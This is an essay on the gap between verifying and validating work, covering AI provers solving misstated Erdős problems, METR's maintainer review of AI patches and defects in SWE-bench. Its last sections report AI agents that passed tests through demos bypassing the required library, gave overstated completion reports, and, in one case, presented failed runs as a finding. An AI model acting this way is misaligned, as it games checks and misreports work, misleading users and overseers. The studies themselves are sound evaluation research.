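The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce proofs, explains how a valid Lean proof can prove something other than the claimed theorem. Someone can prove a complicated statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that is not the Riemann hypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else. If Mathlib doesn't already contain the statement, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that it matches the claim.

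Honest mistakes in stating a problem cause the same trouble. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev describes several he encountered using Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. The formal version of problem 480 mistakenly required *m*, rather than *n*, to be non-zero, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on the mistake. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, made this easier because it gives a value even to expressions that mathematicians consider meaningless, such as division by zero. In problem 56, the known counterexample has a parameter of 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2 because the written conjecture omitted one of its hypotheses. Such errors were more frequent than Alexeev had expected.

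### Problem 124 and the number 1

On the night of 28 November 2025, Alexeev gave Aristotle several open Erdős problems. He woke to an email notification that it had solved problem 124.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers of at least 3, called bases, and a list of all their powers. The task is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

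Erdős published this question in two forms:

| | 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li | Two collections from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| **Does 1 count as a power?** | No | The wording allows it |
| **Can the bases share a common factor?** | No | The wording allows it |
| **Status in December 2025** | Apparently still open | Proved by Aristotle |

The missing condition was the exclusion of 1. Every base has 1 as its zeroth power, so for the bases 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. A known result, Brown's criterion, applies to lists of this kind. If a list in increasing order starts with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. The rest takes three steps:

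1. Call the next entry *M*. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of a base *d* that come before *M* add up to at least (*M* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
2. Add these amounts for all the bases. Since the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) total at least 1, the earlier entries add up to at least *M* − 1.
3. *M* is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries, and Brown's criterion applies.

Without the 1s, each base contributes 1 less to the total in step 2, so with three bases the guarantee drops to *M* − 4 and step 3 fails. The condition about common factors also becomes necessary, because if all the bases are even, every sum is now even.

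Mathematicians noticed the difference quickly, partly because the proof was so short. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems would first have to confirm that the statement was right. Later that day, Bloom confirmed in the thread that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem Erdős had published, but added that it was the easier of two versions. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" and that this had made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

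Erdős's intention in 1997 is less clear. Bloom suggested that he meant the hard version and miswrote it. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention that including 1 would make the problem easy, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked this. If so, Erdős may have meant what he wrote, in which case Aristotle solved the intended problem. Alexeev thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation, but he considers the proof beautiful enough for "The Book", the imaginary volume in which Erdős said God keeps the best proofs.

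In either case the translation into Lean was accurate, and a reviewer who compared the formal statement with the 1997 text would have approved it. Finding the difference required comparing the 1997 text with the 1996 paper, much as comparing two lists of requirements could have saved Mars Polar Lander.

### Fifty correct solutions to the wrong problem

A few days later, Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent named Aletheia on every problem that Bloom's website listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many of its answers survived each stage:

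| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its built-in verifier marked as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed answers | 137 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a different problem from the one intended. A perfect test of correctness would have removed the 137 flawed answers but kept those 50, raising the share of useful answers from 6.5% to 21%.

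The study used Aletheia's verifier, an AI model that judges arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose, rather than Lean. The verifier let through more than twice as many flawed answers as correct ones, so mathematicians had to check the answers themselves. The hardest and longest part of their work was establishing whether a correct answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it, rather than finding errors. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but by the end they had five. The other eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

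Most of the 50 misses came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's website sets out its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for two ways of combining sequences. To get the sixth term, additive convolution uses pairs of numbers that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Aletheia often picked a legitimate meaning other than the one on the website. In other cases, someone, sometimes Erdős himself, had copied a problem wrongly or left out a condition.

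Problem 75 is an example of the last kind. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem is whether there is a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which every large finite piece contains a big set of points with no lines among them. Aletheia used a theorem from 2020 to show that such a graph exists. Another Google model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about.

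Outside experts then told the team that the problem on the website was not the intended one. Bloom's text matched a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had made a mistake there. In the correct form of the stronger question, the graph may have only ℵ₁ points. The second model's graph has 2^ℵ₁ points, a larger infinity, so it doesn't answer that question.

The proof of problem 124 was short, which was a sign that the problem as stated might not be the one Erdős intended. There was no such sign for problem 75, because its solution was not trivial and the website had copied its source faithfully. But Erdős had stated problem 75 correctly in two other papers, from 1982 and 1995. Anyone who compared all the published versions of either problem would have found the discrepancy. This check takes little effort, but it doesn't work for a problem that Erdős published only once, and it may not settle which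 version he meant.

### Whether Lean would have helped

Feng and colleagues argue that formal verification can't solve these difficulties, since an expert must still judge whether a proved statement has the intended meaning. They also point out that Lean covers only a tiny part of the research literature, which limits the results an AI model can use. In a Lean forum thread about the study, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), Joseph Myers wrote that formalization could at least help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the study, wrote that he had pushed for using AI to translate the answers into Lean, but that the team refused because checking the translated statements would take too much effort.

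The argument against Lean is slightly too strong for the most common cause of these mismatches. A formal statement has to specify which convolution is meant, so if someone who knows the website's conventions writes it, the AI model doesn't have to choose. But if the model writes the statement, it can make the same wrong choice in Lean as in English, and the mistake may be harder for a reader to spot.

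Ambiguity seems to be a problem in fully formal searches too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 Erdős statements that people had already written in Lean. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. One of the others, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. The agent disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved that part under another, and a third reading remains open. Lean was right to accept both results because they are about different statements.

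### Separating the two checks

Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. The benchmark he built with Bloom contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom picked as especially interesting and difficult. An AI model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The project divides the checking as follows:

| Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|
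| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel replays all of it. |
| Does it prove exactly this statement? | Comparator compares the statement, and every definition behind it, with a trusted copy. |
| Does the statement express the original problem? | Mathematicians read it. |

The first two questions are verification and need no human judgement. Comparator rejects a proof of a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, or one that keeps the conjecture's wording but changes a definition to make it trivially true. The third question is validation. Software wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. The other 50 came from *Formal Conjectures*, an open library run by Google DeepMind. Its maintainers rely on careful human review and plan to use the company's AlphaProof system to look for mistakes. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the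 one that represented it best.

Bloom is a good choice of reviewer because he has catalogued these problems for years and knows their history. But he is one person with his own view of what matters, and some of his decisions went beyond translation. For example, when a problem contained several questions, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit".

The benchmark's format also changed one problem. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but a model can't prove or disprove a "how many" question, so the benchmark contains three conjectures, one for each number. A model that disproved "exactly 5" would earn a point without finding the answer, although mathematicians would welcome the result.

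Reviewers can get some help from the provers. Alexeev argues that tools like Aristotle can find every kind of mistake in a statement, because a proof or counterexample that comes too easily suggests that something is missing. He found the errors in problems 480 and 56 this way. The method works less well when the flawed problem is hard, as with problem 75.

Correcting the problem statement first gives a better result. The original wording of Erdős problem 728 allowed what Tao called unwanted "trivial" solutions. People on Bloom's website worked out what Erdős had probably meant, and in January 2026 AI solved the problem more or less autonomously and, in Tao's words, "in the spirit of the problem".

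AI systems have become much better at this kind of mathematics since the Aletheia study. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures in the official run of Epoch AI's benchmark, for less than $300 each. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Bloom could read 18 statements closely, but few people could do that for hundreds, so reviewing statements may become the slowest part of the work. A stronger prover doesn't reduce the amount of reviewing needed, and it is better at finding loopholes in careless statements.

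A faithful statement may also capture only part of what mathematicians want. In problem 74, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs by showing that a function with certain properties exists. The Lean theorem establishes only its existence, while the argument behind the theorem appears to give a specific function. Adamczewski and Bloom write that nobody has properly "digested" the new proofs yet, and that the proofs' effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the ideas in them.

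### Proofs about software

Unlike a theorem about numbers, a program has to work in the physical world. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the station's designers had not anticipated. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York.

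In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith concluded that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers work from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world that concerns them, and every model leaves things out. A proof can show that a program agrees with its model, but not that the model agrees with the world. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the relationship between model and world. If the station's model of the sky left out the moon, a program proved correct against that model would have raised the same alarm. Smith thought that such proofs should not be called verification.

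He also asked whose intention a correct program fulfils. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, somebody tells a technician to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do this perfectly and still not bring the peace the people wanted.

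Smith made a partial exception for mathematics because its subject matter is abstract, so the model and the world nearly coincide. The Erdős cases fit this, since no unexpected physical fact undermined any of the proofs. The errors arose in putting a person's intention into writing, and Smith's question about intention applies as much to mathematics as it does to missile systems.

His argument doesn't show how much the unproved part matters in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for evidence in three research prototypes named IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that exchange messages, and each came with a machine-checked proof that its central protocol, the rules for keeping those computers consistent, was correct. The researchers found 16 bugs:

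| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| **Verified protocols** | 0 |
| **Specifications** | 2 |
| **Verification tools** | 3 |
| **Shim layer**, the unverified code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk | 11 |

The search lasted more than eight months and specifically targeted errors in the protocols. Even mature unverified systems of the same kind often contain such errors, so the proofs were effective in preventing them.

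The shim-layer bugs came from false domain assumptions. Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces, as sometimes happens. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages. In one test, a repeated message restored an old value, so a user could see the reply to a request but not the request itself. The proof was still valid because it covered only networks that never repeat messages.

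Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, but they support a more hopeful conclusion than Smith's. The code and specifications containing the bugs typically ran to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs depended on without verification, so engineers can concentrate their tests on those parts. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that tests the assumptions around the proved code but not the code itself, for example by dropping and duplicating messages. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the three they can't detect is in a specification.

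## AI code that passed its tests and was refused by maintainers

Most software comes with tests rather than proofs. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expects, so a set of tests is an executable specification made up of examples. AI companies use tests to measure how well their models write code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, published a study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of it, even after METR adjusted for how often they refuse code written by people.

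### How the benchmark grades a patch

Open-source projects publish their code along with a list of issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. To resolve an issue, someone writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it in a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the patch and either merges it into the software or asks for changes.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects, and it uses tests in place of a maintainer to judge patches. People had already resolved the issues, and the tests come from their pull requests. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, an AI model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix. It then submits a patch without seeing the tests. The patch must pass both the tests that failed on the old code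 and the tests that already passed.

In the notation used for the fire door, the parts are:

- **R:** the patch resolves the issue for the project's users, and maintainers can look after the new code.
- **S:** the patched program passes both sets of tests.
- **W:** a patch that passes these tests also works on inputs they don't cover, leaves the rest of the program intact and is clear enough for other people to maintain.

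### The review

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The patches came from five models that Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

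The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. The counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, and the other 31 appear to be a small sample that had failed. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. They worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written a patch. They could sometimes have guessed, because AI code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a merged human patch.

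The review differed from an ordinary one in two ways. The projects' automatic checks wouldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write, and this request favoured the AI models.

Reviewers' judgements vary, so a refusal doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To measure this variation, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them but rated about 85% as at least 80% ready, so many of the refusals concerned finishing touches.

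The study adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the model's adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests before the adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and would have had its patch merged on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

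Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers refuse good AI patches as often as they refuse good human ones. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its margins of error, but the main result would hold across that range, with an average gap of about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%.

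The gap also appeared in every project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the pytest figure may reflect one strict maintainer. The models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores when METR used a more lenient criterion, counting every patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% ready.

### Why the maintainers refused

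Each of the main reasons for refusal corresponds to a part of W that turned out to be false:

| Reason | What the maintainer found | False assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Core functionality** | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs. | A patch that passes the tests also works on other inputs. |
| **Breaks other code** | The patch resolves the issue but damages something else. | The tests cover everything that the patch could damage. |
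| **Code quality** | The code is wordy or ignores the project's conventions. | Code that passes the tests is clear enough to maintain. |

The mix of reasons for refusal varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests despite faults in their core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many attempts that had previously failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

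These repairs were small, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 larger tasks, for which the human patches averaged more than 500 lines. METR's own staff checked one model's patches on those tasks for faults including missing functionality, too few tests and poor documentation. The two studies can't be compared directly, but longer patches generally give reviewers more places to find fault.

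### Whether approval counts as validation

Maintainers are stakeholders in the code. They will have to repair it in later years, and they know what users complain about. When a patch passes its tests but a maintainer finds that it doesn't resolve the issue, the patch has passed verification and failed validation.

A refusal over code quality is harder to classify. Every project has conventions, some written in a contributor guide and others known only to the maintainers. A maintainer who checks a patch against them is verifying it against a second, partly unwritten specification. The human patches support this reading, because the maintainers refused about a third of them even though all had previously been merged. That would be odd if the maintainers were judging only whether the project needed the change.

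But conventions usually serve a need too. A maintainer who objects to a function's name because it breaks a rule is verifying, while one who objects because future maintainers won't understand the function is validating. METR's "code quality" category includes both kinds of objection. The number of patches that failed validation is therefore between the number refused for faulty behaviour and the total number refused.

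The need behind a convention can also change. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more code. If agents did most of the later repairs, wordy code might bother people less.

The maintainers also judged the patches only by reading them. A fuller validation would involve releasing each fix, asking the person who reported the issue whether it was solved, and counting how often someone had to repair the new code over the following year.

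Project teams can write down some of their unwritten conventions and give them to the model, just as the engineer in the fire exit example could turn an assumption about the cable into a requirement. METR thinks better prompts would probably solve many of the quality problems. Better prompts would help less with a patch based on a misunderstanding of the issue.

### One attempt and older models

METR's study tests a common reading of the benchmark, that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of real issues without help. It isn't a fair comparison between people and AI, because each model had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer replies. The human patches in the baseline were the versions that projects had finally merged. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

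The study provides only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. For scikit-learn alone, the trend was in the opposite direction.

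Small differences in acceptance can have a large effect on other measures, such as a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length. The gap may also help explain a result that surprised METR in 2025, when open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools even though the leading models could complete 40% to 52% of the benchmark's issues alone.

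### Tests that reject good work

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI found many more unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had built in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 problems for defects in their tests and descriptions. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is defective. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

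In one problem, users of the tool pylint want its diagrams to show the types that programmers have written into their code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a function of another name, the tests crash before they check anything. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three issues in one pull request. The model receives the description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

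A patch that fails an unfair test may still be what users need. METR's and OpenAI's estimates of how often this happens conflict less than they appear to. METR's 27 issues were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size with the same result would be compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five. OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, which are the most likely to have unfair tests.

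A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the problem didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

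### Four defects in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter first read the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, which put the number at 249 (34.1%).

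Most of the defects fall into four types. Three cause tests to reject good work, and one causes them to accept bad work:

| Defect | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Overly strict tests** | The tests insist on a detail of the code that the instructions don't mention, like the function name in pylint. | Good work fails. |
| **Underspecified prompt** | The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer, like the two extra issues in SymPy. | Good work fails. |
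| **Misleading prompt** | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. | Work that follows the instructions fails. |
| **Low-coverage tests** | The tests check too little of the requested feature. | Incomplete work passes. |

A misleading prompt differs slightly from the other two cases in which good work is rejected. The tests may describe what the project needs, in which case the rejected patch is useless, but the fault is in the instructions.

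Only low-coverage tests produce the gap between verification and validation. The agents found them in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include incomplete patches that passed. The February audit was even less likely to find such tests, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. METR's maintainers mostly read patches that had passed, so they were better placed to find work that the tests should have rejected.

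The defects can raise a model's score as well as lower it. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but by OpenAI's two counts only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound. Even a model that solved every sound task would need another 8 to 14 points from broken ones to reach 80.3%. It could get them by passing tests that check too little, guessing unstated requirements, or reproducing the original fix from its training data. Adding a fixed allowance for unfair tests therefore wouldn't correct the score.

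OpenAI traces many of the defects to the tests' origin. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with maintainers, not to judge every possible solution. An engineer can look for both kinds of error by writing two extra patches for each task. The tests should accept the patch that solves the problem correctly in a different way and reject the one that leaves part of it unsolved. This takes more work than testing the original fix, which always passes, but it is especially useful when agents can see test results while they work and adjust their code in response.

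### Newer models and the standard for employees

Models have improved considerably since Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest in METR's study, and Epoch AI has tested more recent ones on its own work. The first round, published in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. As in METR's study, it had one attempt and no human help.

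Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the items on the grading list. But if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A checker who confirmed only that the experiment had run and that the report contained a finding would have passed this work. Only someone who wanted to use the result noticed that the finding was false.

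A grading list is also a written specification, so Epoch's study has some of the same ambiguity as METR's. But the people who wrote Epoch's list also use the work, and they can reject an output for a reason they hadn't foreseen and add it to the list. The study's main weakness is its size, since 11 tasks from one organisation may not represent office work in general. The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on its first try. Today's models would therefore probably do better with METR's maintainers than the 2025 models did, though Epoch's results can't show by how much.

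A second round followed in November, and Hong (2026) again found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

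## Coding agents that built for the test suite

The models in METR's study could not see the tests used to grade them, but developers often let coding agents run the tests, read the failures and try again until everything passes. This usually improves the code, but it also shows the agent what the tests cover. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents at Microsoft that worked with and without access to the same tests. Most of the agents with access passed nearly all the tests, but often with a demonstration program that bypassed the library they were supposed to build.

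### The task and the tests

The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components for products such as Teams. Users can sort the table's rows, select them, resize its columns and move around it with the keyboard. Microsoft wrote the original for React, a framework for web interfaces, and the agents' version had to use Angular, another such framework. They had to deliver a library, a set of parts that other developers can use in their own applications. The task file specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos".

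A running program served as the main specification. The agents could read the original's code, about 5,800 lines, and wherever the written task was ambiguous, the original was correct by definition, including its bugs. This avoids the difficulty with the Erdős problems, whose author can no longer explain what he meant. But the program defines only how the table behaves, and the requirement for a reusable library came from the written task.

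The researchers used 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking that the rows change order. The original passes all of them, as would any correct copy. Agents with access to the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Since a browser cannot display a library directly, the tests ran on a demo, a small application that shows the table in various configurations. Agents that used the tests wrote their own demos.

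Both agents were versions of GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- **No tests:** the agent checks its work however it likes, and the researchers run the 222 tests afterwards.
- **Tests with a warning:** the agent can run the tests, but its instructions describe them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
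- **Tests without the warning:** the instructions omit this phrase and some working advice. They tell the agent to stop when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

### What the audit found

A passing test shows that the demo behaves correctly, but not whether the behaviour comes from the library or from the demo's own code. The researchers therefore audited four parts of each library: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as "unused" if the library contained it but the demo had its own copy, and as "missing" if the library had no working code for it.

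| Agent and condition | Scores out of 222 | Runs with unused or missing parts | Parts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, no tests** | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| **GPT, no tests** | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| **Claude, tests with a warning** | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| **GPT, tests with a warning** | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 12 |
| **Claude, tests without the warning** | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
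| **GPT, tests without the warning** | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 12 |

Agents without access to the tests wrote real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. When agents had access to the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of the 12 at least one part of the library was unused or missing.

The score of 161 came from a GPT run that had access to the tests but never ran them. The agent opened the test tool's help page, built a library in about nine minutes and stopped. Its library resembled those from the runs without tests. The problem appeared only in runs where the agent worked with the tests, so access alone didn't cause it.

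The zeros in the first two rows are slightly less impressive than they look. Those runs delivered no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each that called the library. The audit could therefore have found missing parts in those runs, but not unused ones. It also passed arrow-key navigation in one Claude library that had no code for it. Counting only missing parts, the comparison is 8 of 48 with access against 1 of 24 without.

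### Switching off the library

The researchers confirmed the audit with an ablation, a test that disables one part of a system to find out what depends on it. In a GPT run that scored 222, all 29 column-resizing tests passed. When the researchers replaced the library's resizing code with code that does nothing, all 29 still passed, because the demo was resizing the columns itself.

The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run that had also scored 222, which shows that the tests can detect broken resizing. The researchers disabled each of the 12 unused parts in turn, and no score changed. They also disabled three parts that were in use, and disabling each one caused failures. The fire exit can be tested in a similar way. If a tester unplugs the smoke detector and the door still opens when there is smoke, something else must be opening it.

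An unused part might still work if a developer called it, but the score provides no evidence either way, because the tests never ran that code.

### Why accurate tests misled

In the notation used for the fire door, the parts are:

- **R:** other developers can build working tables from the library.
- **S:** the demo passes the 222 tests.
- **W:** when the demo behaves correctly, it does so by using the library.

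The researchers made sure that a correct library would pass every test. Relying on the score requires the converse, that any library that passes every test is correct, and this holds only if W is true. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions because they required an unstated function name. The researchers' tests did not have this fault, but they accepted a table in the wrong place.

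Access to the tests made W less safe to assume. A plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test directly, is that an agent that runs the tests repeatedly sees failures in the demo, and the quickest fix is often to change the demo. The Claude agent didn't always take this shortcut. In four of its six runs with access, including one without the warning, it scored 222 with a demo that used the library for all four audited parts.

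The written task required a reusable library, so the affected runs fail verification against the whole task even though they pass the tests. Similarly, Mars Polar Lander's height limit appeared in one document but not in the list that testers worked from. Reusability would have been awkward to test because each agent could design its library's internals as it wished, and no single demo could call every library. For the runs without tests, the researchers' demos needed up to 382 lines of code just to adapt to a library's design.

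Validating the library would mean giving it to a developer and asking for a table that isn't in the demo. In the worst run, the developer would have found no library.

### What the agents reported

The GPT agent in that run finished by reporting "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and 222 passed tests. The researchers counted 221 passes, but a much bigger problem was that the agent had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library.

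Another GPT agent accurately listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among its work, but the test result beside the list was for the demo's own copies of those services. A third agent declared its component library complete when three of the four audited parts were missing. A user who read only these messages would have had no reason to look further, but searching the demo's code for calls to the library would have exposed all three cases.

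In its working notes, one GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three parts. A Claude agent also wrote about finding the "minimum implementation needed" from the tests, but its demo used the library throughout, so such remarks are an unreliable warning sign.

Ma and colleagues consider two explanations. The agents may have known that the tests were only a stand-in for the task and exploited them anyway, or they may not have noticed the difference. The working notes lend some support to the first explanation, and the confident final messages lend some to the second. The researchers could read only summaries of the agents' reasoning, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

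### Two agents and one task

The Claude agent left parts unused or missing in two of its six runs with access, both of them runs without the warning. The GPT agent did so in five of six, and the exception was the run in which it ignored the tests. The warning didn't stop the GPT agent. It may have helped the Claude agent, but even if it had no effect, chance alone would put both affected runs in the group without the warning one time in five.

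Even the difference between the agents is uncertain. If both were equally prone to the problem, a split at least this unfavourable to GPT would occur by chance about one time in eight. Copilot also gives each model its own instructions and tools, so any real difference could come from Copilot's setup rather than the model.

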